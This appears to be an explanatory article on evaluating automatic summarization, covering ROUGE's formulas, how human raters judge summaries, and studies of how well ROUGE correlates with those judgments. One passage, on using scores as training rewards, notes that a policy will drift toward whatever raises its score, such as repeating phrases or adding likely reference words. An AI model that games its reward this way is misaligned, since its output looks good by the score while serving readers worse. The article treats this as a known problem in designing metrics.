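# ROUGE and Learned Human-Preference Rewards for Automatic Summarization

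## How ROUGE scores a summary and what people are asked to judge

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping the content that matters most. Researchers have mostly worked on news articles, and since the late 2010s the leading programs have been neural networks that write a summary word by word. Developers need to score these summaries, both to tell whether a change helped and to give the program something to improve on. For most of the period since 2004, they used ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and phrases a machine-written summary shares with a human-written one. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups instead collected people's judgments of summaries, trained a second model to predict those judgments, and used its prediction as the score. Which score should a summarizer learn to raise if the aim is summaries that readers find good?

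The candidate summary is the one being scored, and the reference summary, usually written by a person, is the one it is compared with. ROUGE is reference-based, meaning it requires a reference summary. A model of human judgment can be reference-free, taking only the source document and the candidate as input.

Summarizers are broadly either extractive, copying sentences or fragments from the source, or abstractive, writing their own wording. Abstractive summarizers can compress and paraphrase, but they can also make things up. In practice, some systems combine the two approaches. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a large re-evaluation of summarization systems and metrics, lists as abstractive both the Pointer Generator, which at each step either picks a word from its vocabulary or copies one from the article, and a system that first extracts important sentences and then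 rewrites them. The distinction matters because ROUGE counts shared words, so it scores copying and paraphrasing very differently.

### From shared words to a score

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004, in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. It is an "understudy" because it is used in place of a human judge. ROUGE's basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. For example, "the dog bit" contains three 1-grams (single words) and two 2-grams ("the dog" and "dog bit").

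ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that the candidate and the reference have in common. If an n-gram occurs twice in one text and once in the other, it counts as one match. For a reference $r$ and a candidate $c$,

$$\text{match}_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_r(g),\ \text{count}_c(g)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all distinct n-grams $g$. Dividing the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference gives recall, the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the candidate gives precision, the share of the candidate that also stands in the reference:

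$$R_n = \frac{\text{match}_n}{\sum_g \text{count}_r(g)}, \qquad P_n = \frac{\text{match}_n}{\sum_g \text{count}_c(g)}, \qquad F1_n = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

Lin defined ROUGE-N as a recall. Recall alone favours length, since a candidate that reprints the whole article will contain most of the reference's words, and researchers now usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 also has a form that is easy to work out by hand: twice the matches, divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts. (BLEU, the main metric of machine translation, is a relative of ROUGE that rests on precision and adds a penalty for candidates that are too short.)

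ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It uses the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and a candidate of $k$ words,

$$R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(r,c)}{m}, \qquad P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(r,c)}{k}, \qquad F_L = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R_L P_L}{R_L + \beta^2 P_L}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight recall gets, and $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary F1. For summaries of several sentences, Lin also defined a version that matches each reference sentence against all the candidate's sentences and pools the matched words.

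Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the postman" and a summarizer produces "the postman bit the dog". Both texts contain the same five words, so ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.0. Each has four 2-grams, and they share three of them ("the dog", "bit the" and "the postman"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The longest common subsequence is "the bit the", three words out of five, so ROUGE-L is 0.6. For each metric, recall, precision and F1 are equal because the two texts are the same length.

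The candidate "A mail carrier was attacked by a dog" has eight words and shares only "dog" with the reference. Its recall is 1/5, its precision is 1/8, and its F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. The two texts share no 2-grams.

| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the postman bit the dog | no | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A mail carrier was attacked by a dog | yes | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

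The false summary scores higher than the true one on all three variants. The example is contrived, and word overlap does carry some information about content, because two accurate summaries of the same news story will usually share names, places and numbers, while a summary of the wrong event will share few of them. But two weaknesses in the example remain in longer texts: swapping who did what to whom barely lowers the score, and saying the right thing in other words lowers it a great deal. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) describe both problems in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text. They note that similarity scores can favour a text that looks like the reference but means something else, and that no small set of references covers all the good ways of writing a summary.

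ROUGE scores also depend on settings that the formulas do not specify. Users must decide how to split text into words and whether to reduce words to their stems, so that "biting" matches "bites". When a document has several reference summaries, they can take the best score or the average. Papers often omit these settings, even though the settings can change scores substantially, and several common ROUGE packages contain errors. Two published ROUGE-1 scores are therefore not always comparable.

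### What raters look for

People judging a summary read it and the source, often without seeing a reference, and then answer questions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on training summarizers from human judgments, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage is how much of the source's important information the summary contains, accuracy is how well the source supports the summary's statements, and coherence is how easy the summary is to read on its own. All four ratings were based on the idea that a summary has to convey the source faithfully to someone who will never read it.

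Other studies divide summary quality differently. Fabbri and colleagues used coherence, consistency (agreement with the facts in the source), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of important content). *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a comparison of language models' summaries with human-written ones, had people rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and rank the summaries overall. "Accuracy", "consistency" and "faithfulness" mean nearly the same thing here, as do "coverage", "relevance" and "informativeness". Conciseness adds something new, because it trades off against coverage.

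A single summary can score high on one of these qualities and low on another. Fabbri and colleagues print three machine-written summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. Expert raters gave the first one 5 out of 5 on every quality. The second says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency. The third, which says the incident was "caught on camera camera camera", got 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The mistake in the second summary takes up a few of its roughly sixty words, so correcting it would hardly change an n-gram count.

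A metric's agreement with human judgment can also depend a good deal on who the raters are. Crowd workers, hired online and paid by the task, scored the same three summaries. For consistency, they gave the flawless summary 3.8 and the manhole-cover one 3.4, a gap of 0.4 compared with the experts' 3.0. For relevance, they rated the flawed summary slightly higher.

All of these marks come from rating scales, one of the two common formats. The rater scores each summary from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7 on each quality. Researchers call these Likert scales. The scores show how good a summary is on each quality. They also allow comparisons between summaries that no rater saw side by side, but one rater's 5 may be another's 6.

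In a paired comparison, the rater sees two summaries of the same source and picks the better one, so raters don't need a shared scale. The results can be reported as an easily understood figure, such as the percentage of times that people prefer a system's summary to the reference. However, a single choice doesn't show why the rater preferred one summary or by how much, and one summary wins even if both are terrible. Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons for training and for their main tests on Reddit posts, but they switched to a 7-point scale for news articles. Their models' news summaries were about half as long as those of the systems trained on news, and raters who choose directly between a short summary and a long one are partly judging length.

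Length complicates judging in any format, because a longer summary can cover more and there is no correct trade-off between coverage and brevity. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only posts whose reference summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but this did not remove the effect of length entirely.

Raters also need to understand what counts as a better summary. In an earlier, similar project, the hired raters favoured summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers on 77% (±2 points) of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4 points), compared with 50% expected by chance. Even people who have discussed the task at length disagree on about a quarter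 of the pairs, which limits how closely an automatic score can be expected to match human judgments.

None of this tests whether a summary is useful. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which looks at the text itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which looks at how the text affects people doing a job. They put the intrinsic share of recent work at 90% or higher. In the blog post *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes an extrinsic test of software that drafts notes on doctors' consultations. Doctors correct each draft before it goes into the record, so the researchers measured how long the corrections took. Such tests are rare in the literature on training summarizers, where "quality" nearly always means ratings or preferences given by people who had no use for the summary themselves.

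### News articles and Reddit posts

CNN/DailyMail, one of two datasets that recur throughout this research, pairs news articles with short bullet-point summaries. Researchers built it in 2015 to test question answering, and others converted it to summarization a year later. Fabbri and colleagues recount that it became a standard dataset for training summarizers, with ROUGE as the default automatic metric. The bullet points were never meant to be exemplary summaries, and their quality is uneven.

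News has a quirk that makes it an odd test. Journalists put the main facts first, so a program that copies an article's first three sentences produces a decent summary with no intelligence at all. Researchers call this the lead-3 baseline, and it is hard to beat. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes a survey of papers from 2020 and 2021 that compared systems on CNN/DailyMail. In one of them a sentence-selecting system called PacSum reached a ROUGE-1 of 40.26, and simply copying the opening sentences reached 39.69. (Papers usually multiply ROUGE by 100.)

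The second collection comes from Reddit, a discussion site where people often add a one- or two-sentence summary to their long posts, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The full dataset has about 3 million posts with these summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept only forums that a general reader can follow and summaries within their length limits, which left 123,169 posts. They preferred this dataset to CNN/DailyMail because copying sentences from a Reddit post does not summarize it well. A person asking for advice may not reach the point until the last line, and simple extractive baselines did poorly with their raters.

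In one of the published example posts, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. His own TL;DR has 21 words. A supervised model, trained to imitate reference summaries, wrote 25 words that mention the beach and ask what to bring and do. A model trained on human preferences wrote 29 words (counting "I'm" as two), adding that he is nervous and that they will cycle there.

Each of the two model summaries shares 11 words with the reference. ROUGE-1 F1 is therefore 22/46, or 0.48, for the supervised model, and 22/50, or 0.44, for the other. The order reverses on ROUGE-2, where the supervised summary shares three 2-grams with the reference and scores 0.14, while the other shares four and scores 0.17. The matches that decide this are fragments like "going to" and "what to". A human rater would consider whether a reader wants to know about the nerves or the bicycles, but in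 both scores these details only add words to the denominator. One post doesn't show how ROUGE behaves on average over thousands, where much of this noise cancels out, but training uses scores on single summaries.

### Comparing, selecting and training

People use a summary score for three jobs, and a score can be good enough for one of them and fail at another.

Comparing systems is the least demanding use of ROUGE. A researcher runs two summarizers on the same few hundred or few thousand articles, averages each system's scores, and judges the one with the higher average to be better. Scoring errors on individual summaries do little harm if they affect both systems alike, but they skew the comparison if they don't, as when one system paraphrases more than the other.

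Selecting among outputs is a harder test of a score, because the score has to rank different summaries of the same document and its errors do not average out. The standard method is best-of-N, in which a model that writes with some randomness produces N summaries of one document, the score rates them all, and the user keeps the top one. The model itself does not change. A larger N makes the selection stronger. If scores vary continuously, the best of 9 samples scores on average at the 90th percentile of the model's outputs, and the best of 99 at the 99th. If the score were unrelated to quality, best-of-N would do no better than picking at random, despite the extra computation. The method also suits experiments, because two scores can choose from the same set of summaries and people can then judge the choices. ROUGE can select only where a reference already exists, so unlike a reference-free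 score, it cannot be used on a new document that nobody has summarized.

The third use of a score is in training. Training usually starts with a supervised model, which learns to give high probability to each word of the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues object that this objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate poor references as much as good ones. Training on a score for the finished summary is one way to address these problems.

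Reinforcement learning is the usual technique for that. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a complete summary, receives a single number for it (the reward), and adjusts so that summaries with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Ordinary training would need to know how a tiny change in the model changes the score, and a count of shared words offers no such slope, since a word either matches or does not. Reinforcement learning works around this by adjusting probabilities. In its simplest form the update follows

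$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b)\ \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the document, $y$ a summary that the policy sampled, $R$ the reward, $b$ a baseline such as the average reward, and $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, gives to that summary. A summary that scores above the baseline gets a push upward in proportion to the difference. The formula is indifferent to where $R$ comes from. It can be ROUGE, or it can be the output of a reward model, a model trained on human ratings or comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used a refinement called PPO, which keeps each step small, and it was expensive: training their 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor, spread over many of them.

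Using a score as a training reward is a harder test of it than using it to compare finished systems. In a comparison, the summaries are already written when they are scored, whereas a policy in training moves toward whatever raises the score, including summaries unlike any the score's designers had in mind. If repeating a phrase or adding words likely to appear in the reference raises the score, the policy will shift toward doing that. A decent record at comparing systems is therefore weak evidence that a score will work as a reward.

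### How widely researchers used ROUGE

ROUGE was nearly universal in summarization research when the first learned rewards appeared. Reiter cites a survey by Gehrmann and colleagues, which found that all the papers introducing new summarization models at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. Researchers had also told him that a new model with poor ROUGE scores was almost impossible to publish, whatever human evaluation showed. He wrote his post because a student had run several popular summarizers and could not see the problem with them. Their summaries scored well on ROUGE but were full of invented statements.

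Papers often ranked summarization systems by tiny differences in ROUGE scores. In the 2022 survey of results on CNN/DailyMail, the top two systems in one paper scored 43.77 and 43.61 on ROUGE-1, and the top two in another scored 41.00 and 40.88. The gap between SimCLS and GSum was larger, at 0.73 points. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between picking the best model and finding out how good a model is. Ranking by ROUGE attempts only the first.

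Language models have since changed how people write and judge summaries, but ROUGE is still widely used. *References Matter* (2025) counted metrics in recent summarization papers from three conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them. BERTScore, which compares words by the similarity of their numerical representations in a language model, came second with 44%. The earlier count of 100% included only papers with new models, so the two ROUGE figures are not directly comparable. ROUGE remains popular mostly for practical reasons: it is simple, takes little compute, is reproducible, and adapts easily to other languages.

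*Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a larger count, used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Among the 734 summarization papers in its final sample, ROUGE was also the dominant automatic metric, followed by BERTScore. Language-model judges, which are general models prompted to rate a text, have spread since 2023, and the share of summarization papers with human evaluation fell between 2024 and 2025. The extraction makes mistakes, so small differences in the counts are not very reliable, but ROUGE's lead is large.

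The same study had people read 50 papers to check whether researchers say what their metrics are supposed to measure. Researchers explained what ROUGE was meant to measure in only 11% of cases, and their explanations differed. One paper used it to measure relevance, another the reuse of text, and another grammar and redundancy.

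## Correlation studies comparing ROUGE with human judgments

Researchers test ROUGE by asking people to judge a set of summaries, scoring the same summaries with ROUGE, and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. Published correlations range from above 0.9 to below zero, so the common complaint that ROUGE "correlates poorly with human judgment" is true of only some studies. Much of this variation arises because the studies compared different things.

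### Averaging before or after

Suppose that $J$ systems each summarize the same $N$ documents. Let $x_i^j$ be the ROUGE score of system $j$'s summary of document $i$, and $z_i^j$ the human rating of that summary. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the two standard calculations. System-level correlation averages first and correlates afterwards:

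$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{Corr}\big([\bar{x}^1, \dots, \bar{x}^J],\ [\bar{z}^1, \dots, \bar{z}^J]\big), \qquad \bar{x}^j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^j, \quad \bar{z}^j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^j$$

Summary-level correlation compares the $J$ summaries of a single document with one another, and then averages the results over documents:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Corr}\big([x_i^1, \dots, x_i^J],\ [z_i^1, \dots, z_i^J]\big)$$

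Researchers comparing finished systems need ROUGE to correlate highly with human judgments at the system level. Picking the best of several summaries, or training on the score, requires high correlation at the level of individual summaries.

A metric can correlate well with human judgments at the system level but badly at the summary level. If it makes large random errors on single summaries, averaging over hundreds of documents removes most of them, so only the summary-level correlation suffers. The reverse also happens. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) reports results for MoverScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their words. On systems that summarize by copying sentences, its correlation was 0.74 at the summary level and only 0.05 at the system level. One possible reason is that such systems can be nearly equal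 on average even when their summaries of any given article differ a lot.

"Corr" stands for one of three coefficients, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ does the same after replacing the scores with ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs: if the metric and the people put $P$ pairs in the same order and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

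$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}, \qquad \text{share of pairs ranked correctly} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

A Kendall $\tau$ of 0 means that a metric orders pairs no better than chance, 0.08 means that it puts 54% of pairs in the right order, and 0.45 means about 72%. Pearson values are usually higher than Kendall values for the same data. When both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, an $r$ of 0.9 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.71, so comparing coefficients from different studies requires some care.

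### The DUC and TAC contests

ROUGE's best results come from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), contests in which assessors for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged summarizers. The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) later continued them. *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) analysed the contests of 2005 to 2007. Each system received a question and 25 to 50 newswire articles, and wrote an answer of at most 250 words. NIST's assessors wrote four reference summaries for each of the 45 or 50 topics a year. They also rated every submission from 1 to 5 for "content responsiveness", meaning how much of its information helped answer the question.

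Among the machine systems alone, the best ROUGE variant reached a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.94 in 2005, 0.90 in 2006 and 0.91 in 2007. Picking the best variant after the fact slightly overstates ROUGE's performance, but plain ROUGE-2 also correlated well, at 0.83 in 2006 and 0.88 in 2007.

The conditions suited a word-counting metric, though. There were four references instead of one, every summary had the same length limit, and most systems copied sentences from the articles. The person who rated the summaries for a topic had also always written one of its references. Assessors rated their own summaries higher than other people's (4.88 against 4.61 in 2005), so they may also have favoured machine summaries that resembled their own, which would raise the correlation between human ratings and ROUGE.

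Even in these data, Conroy and Dang found what they called a "metric gap". The top systems matched the human summarizers on ROUGE, within statistical error, but every system was significantly worse than the humans on responsiveness. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.9 among systems, because such a correlation shows only that better systems tend to score higher, not that a given ROUGE score means the same quality for a machine as for a person.

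Part of the gap came from language quality. In 2007, the 17 systems that ended their summaries in the middle of a sentence averaged 2.46 for responsiveness, significantly lower than the 2.79 averaged by the 15 that ended with a complete sentence. The groups' ROUGE-2 averages, 0.092 and 0.098, did not differ significantly. Because the groups contained different systems, the broken sentences may not explain the whole difference in ratings. But the 2006 results also suggest that language quality mattered. That year the assessors gave an overall mark as well as a content mark. The overall mark was a gut reaction to both readability and content, and the best ROUGE correlation fell from 0.90 for content to 0.85 for the overall mark. When Conroy and Dang combined several ROUGE scores with human ratings of grammar and focus, the correlation with the overall mark rose to 0.89.

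*Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* (Graham, 2015) compared 192 variants of ROUGE with human scores from DUC 2004, giving equal weight to coverage and linguistic quality. The variants combine eight ways of matching words with the choice of whether to apply stemming, whether to remove common words such as "the", whether to use precision, recall or F1, and whether to take the mean or median over summaries.

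Graham found system-level Pearson correlations from 0.29 to 0.79 across ROUGE variants. The best variant was ROUGE-2 precision, averaged over summaries, with stemming and without common words. Variants closer to current practice, which use F1 without stemming or word removal, reached 0.75 for ROUGE-2, 0.64 for ROUGE-1 and 0.59 for ROUGE-L. The translation metric BLEU reached 0.80, which was not significantly higher than the best ROUGE variant. Precision did better than the field had assumed. Among the variants that no other variant significantly beat, about half used precision and under a quarter used recall. Graham suspected that earlier tests had favoured recall because they compared ROUGE only with human coverage scores, which are themselves a kind of recall.

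The choice of ROUGE variant affects which system ranks first. Graham rescored twelve systems from an earlier published comparison, replacing its ROUGE-2 recall with her best variant. The fourth-place system moved to first, and the second-place system dropped to seventh. Only 0.14 points had separated the two in the original ranking.

### Neural systems on news articles

By the late 2010s the DUC and TAC systems were out of date. Fabbri and colleagues recount Maxime Peyrard's 2019 finding that standard metrics agree with one another on summaries in the quality range of the TAC contests, but diverge widely in the higher range that newer systems had reached. Two metrics that rank the same summaries differently cannot both match human judgment. Finding out which is wrong takes human ratings of modern summaries, which Peyrard called for collecting. Bhandari and colleagues cite an earlier finding,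 by Rankel and co-workers in 2013, that ROUGE's correlation with human judgment on TAC data fell when only the best systems were compared.

Two groups published such ratings in 2020, both for 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail. Bhandari and colleagues gathered the output of 25 high-scoring systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. They broke each reference summary into about ten short statements of fact, and four crowd workers marked which ones they could infer from each machine summary. In one published example, the reference reports Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto and contains 13 facts. The workers found seven of them in the system's summary, including the score and the day, but not the club's progress to the semi-finals. Bhandari and colleagues dropped the workers who most often disagreed with the majority, which left 7,742 of the 10,000 annotations.

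On the abstractive systems, and on both kinds together, ROUGE-2 had a significantly higher system-level correlation with the human scores than any of the other seven metrics, including newer ones based on language models. MoverScore and JS-2, an older metric that compares how often each 2-gram occurs in the two texts, had done best on the old TAC data, so the ranking of metrics did not carry over from one dataset to the other. However, the human score in this study also measures overlap with the reference, though in meaning rather than words. A summary full of important facts that the reference happened to omit would get a low human score as well as a low ROUGE score.

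Bhandari and colleagues found mixed results for the best systems when they removed the weaker ones step by step and recalculated the correlations. Among abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 kept its high correlation with human judgments however few systems remained. When extractive and abstractive systems were pooled, every metric's correlation fell as the pool shrank and became negative for the smallest groups. They did not test for significance because so few systems were left. Still, the pattern fits how ROUGE works, since it scores copying and paraphrasing differently and a mixed pool of good systems contains both.

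In the other study, *SummEval*, three experts read each article and then rated summaries from 16 systems on four separate qualities. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ at the system level and, in brackets, the share of system pairs that ROUGE ranks in the same order as the experts.

| Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.25 (63%) | 0.16 (58%) | 0.07 (54%) |
| Consistency | 0.53 (76%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.15 (57%) |
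| Fluency | 0.52 (76%) | 0.48 (74%) | 0.26 (63%) |
| Relevance | 0.41 (71%) | 0.29 (65%) | 0.24 (62%) |

These correlations are moderate at best, even though Fabbri and colleagues scored each summary against 11 references instead of the usual one, which tends to help ROUGE. The weak result for coherence is unsurprising because shuffling a summary's sentences would hardly change its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores.

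ROUGE's high correlation with consistency is odd, because a metric that barely changes when a summary swaps subject and object should not be good at detecting factual errors. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that most of the systems copied long stretches of the article. A system that copies makes few factual errors, and it also reproduces phrases that reference writers tend to keep. In support of this, the average length of the copied fragments, which can be calculated without a reference, had a $\tau$ of 0.65 with consistency, higher than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. ROUGE's correlation with consistency may therefore be a by-product of copying, in which case it would be weaker among systems that paraphrase.

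The correlation between the experts' and crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries was close to zero, so a metric that agrees with one group can't agree well with the other. The experts agreed only moderately with each other at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked their outlying marks and could see the other experts' marks.

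### Half a point of ROUGE

All the system-level correlations so far are higher for metrics that can tell good systems from bad ones, but papers usually compare systems with nearly equal scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, by Deutsch, Dror and Roth, adapted the calculation to such comparisons in two steps, using the human ratings from both 2020 studies.

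Papers report ROUGE averaged over all 11,490 test articles in CNN/DailyMail, but correlation studies had calculated it only on the 100 articles with human ratings. Deutsch et al. calculated ROUGE on the full test set and used the 100 rated articles only for the human scores. This cut the variance of each system's automatic score by about 99% and narrowed the confidence intervals around the correlations by 51% on average for *SummEval* and 16% for the Bhandari data. The old intervals had been very wide. For ROUGE-2 on *SummEval*, the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, or from almost no correlation to a strong one.

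The second step determines which pairs of systems the calculation compares. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs and 25 systems form 300. Many of these pairs are easy to rank. In the Bhandari data, for example, the systems' ROUGE scores fall into low, middle and high clusters separated by around 5 points. The study surveyed recent papers and found an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail, so it calculated $\tau$ only on pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.5 points of each other.

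| Pairs compared | *SummEval* | Bhandari data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 (72%) | 0.73 (87%) |
| Within 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 | 0.08 (54%) | 0.00 (50%) |

On this evidence, a typical published gain in ROUGE carries almost no information about which system people would prefer.

Deutsch and his co-authors acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the *SummEval* pairs, about a fifth, lie within 0.5 points, so a $\tau$ of 0.08 corresponds to 13 pairs in the right order and 11 in the wrong order. One more correct pair would double it. Any imperfect metric will also do worse on pairs that it scores almost equally, although BERTScore held up better here. Its $\tau$ on *SummEval* fell from 0.77 to 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores, but it still put 71% of them in the right order.

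The human rankings are also noisy. When systems were ranked by human score on random sets of articles, two such rankings agreed with a $\tau$ of at most 0.8 to 0.85. If two systems are so close that their human order is nearly arbitrary, even a perfect metric would match that order only about half the time. The values of 0.08 and 0.0 could therefore mean that ROUGE cannot detect small differences, that 100 articles are too few to establish which system people prefer, or some of both. The paper presents these values as the best available estimates. It also points out that because ROUGE gets large differences right, many small gains over several years probably add up to better systems, even if many of the individual gains are illusory.

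A later and larger dataset helps distinguish between the two explanations. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) introduced RoSE, a benchmark that includes summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles by 12 recent systems. As in the Bhandari study, crowd workers checked which facts from the reference each summary contained. The researchers sorted the 66 pairs of systems into six groups of 11, from the smallest difference in human score to the largest. Converted from $\tau$ into counts, the results show that ROUGE-1 ordered 6 of the 11 closest pairs correctly, 9 of the next 11, and all of the remaining 44. All its mistakes were therefore among the third of pairs with the closest human scores. This is more favorable to ROUGE than the other 2022 result, but the practical problem remains, because new systems tend to score close to their predecessors.

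Liu and colleagues also calculated how often a human study would detect a real difference. With 100 articles, the chance of a statistically significant result is only about 20% for two systems that differ by 1 to 2 points of ROUGE-1 recall. With 500 articles it is about 50%. Recent papers typically had people judge 50 to 100 articles, so a half-point gain in ROUGE and a human study of that size are usually weak evidence that one system is better.

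### Single summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) wanted a reward for training summarizers. They accepted that ROUGE ranks systems reliably, but training depends on the scores of individual summaries, so they examined how ROUGE correlates with human judgments at the summary level.

Böhm and colleagues used ratings that other researchers had collected for 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four neural systems plus the reference, for a total of 2,500. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of every summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two of its five. They then measured what share of the summaries a metric picked as good were good, and what share of the good summaries the metric found.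 METEOR, in the table below, also matches synonyms and word stems. The metrics in the last two rows compare numerical representations of the whole summary and the whole reference.

| Metric | Spearman's ρ | Picks that were good | Good summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| METEOR | 0.305 | 40.9% | 44.4% |
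| InferSent similarity | 0.329 | 41.7% | 46.0% |
| BERT similarity | 0.312 | 44.0% | 48.4% |

More than half of ROUGE's picks were wrong. Barring ties, at most two in five summaries can count as good under this definition, so a random choice would be right at most 40% of the time. If many articles had fewer than two good summaries, the random rate would be lower and ROUGE would look better by comparison. Either way, ROUGE is a weak guide to the best summaries. Böhm and colleagues also found that summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings, so ROUGE-2 would give little direction to a policy that already writes decent summaries.

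None of the alternatives does much better, which suggests that exact word matching isn't the only problem. All of these metrics compare the candidate with a single reference. That reference is also one of the five summaries and gets a perfect score when compared with itself, so the figures depend partly on how much the raters liked the references. Noise in the ratings also matters more at this level. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier work by Owczarzak and others, which found that inconsistent annotators hardly affected the ranking of systems but did affect the ranking of single summaries.

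Other studies found higher summary-level correlations. In the RoSE data, ROUGE-1's Kendall correlation with the fact-based human score was 0.47 for single CNN/DailyMail summaries, which means the two ranked 73% of pairs in the same order. It was 0.44 on SamSum, a set of chat conversations, and 0.29 on XSum, another news dataset. The system-level correlations were 0.79, 0.93 and 0.71 respectively. Bhandari and colleagues even found that for extractive summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, most metrics, with the ROUGE family among the strongest, correlated better with human judgments when comparing single summaries than when comparing systems. This seems to contradict Böhm and colleagues, who used articles from the same dataset, but Bhandari's raters looked for the reference's facts in the summary, while Böhm's judged the summary's overall quality.

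### Raters with and without the reference

Liu and colleagues directly tested the effect of the raters' task. They had workers from one pool rate the same 12 systems' summaries of 100 articles, on a scale from 1 to 5, in three tasks. In the first task the workers saw only the summaries, in the second they also saw the article, and in the third they compared each summary with the reference. The table gives the system-level $\tau$ between each metric's F1 score and the ratings.

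| Metric | Summary only | With the article | With the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.78 |

ROUGE-1 ordered about 92% of pairs correctly under one human evaluation protocol and 39% under another, although both used the same systems and the same pool of workers. A correlation with human judgment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the judges were comparing.

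The ratings made with the article have serious problems of their own and shouldn't be treated as the true ones, even though readers of a summary never see a reference. At the system level, they had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the ratings from workers who hadn't seen the article, and of 0.88 with summary length. The workers may mostly have rewarded longer summaries, regardless of what the article said. They also agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22). In a small follow-up with four workers, a worker's rating of a summary with the article correlated more strongly with that worker's own rating without it (0.40) than with the other workers' ratings (0.19).

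The negative values in the table are thus partly a failing of ROUGE and partly a sign that these workers liked longer summaries. All 12 systems wrote longer summaries than the references, which averaged 55 words, and F1 penalizes extra words that don't match. Expert raters in *SummEval* also judged relevance with the article in front of them, but their ratings correlated positively with ROUGE-1 ($\tau$ = 0.41).

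Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks on summaries by GPT-3, a general language model not trained on CNN/DailyMail. Workers who had the article gave GPT-3 the highest rating of the four systems (3.76), while workers who compared its summaries with the reference gave it the lowest (2.74). Workers with the article rated the references at 2.94, below all four systems. A metric that rewards similarity to the references can rank a system last even when readers prefer its summaries to the references.

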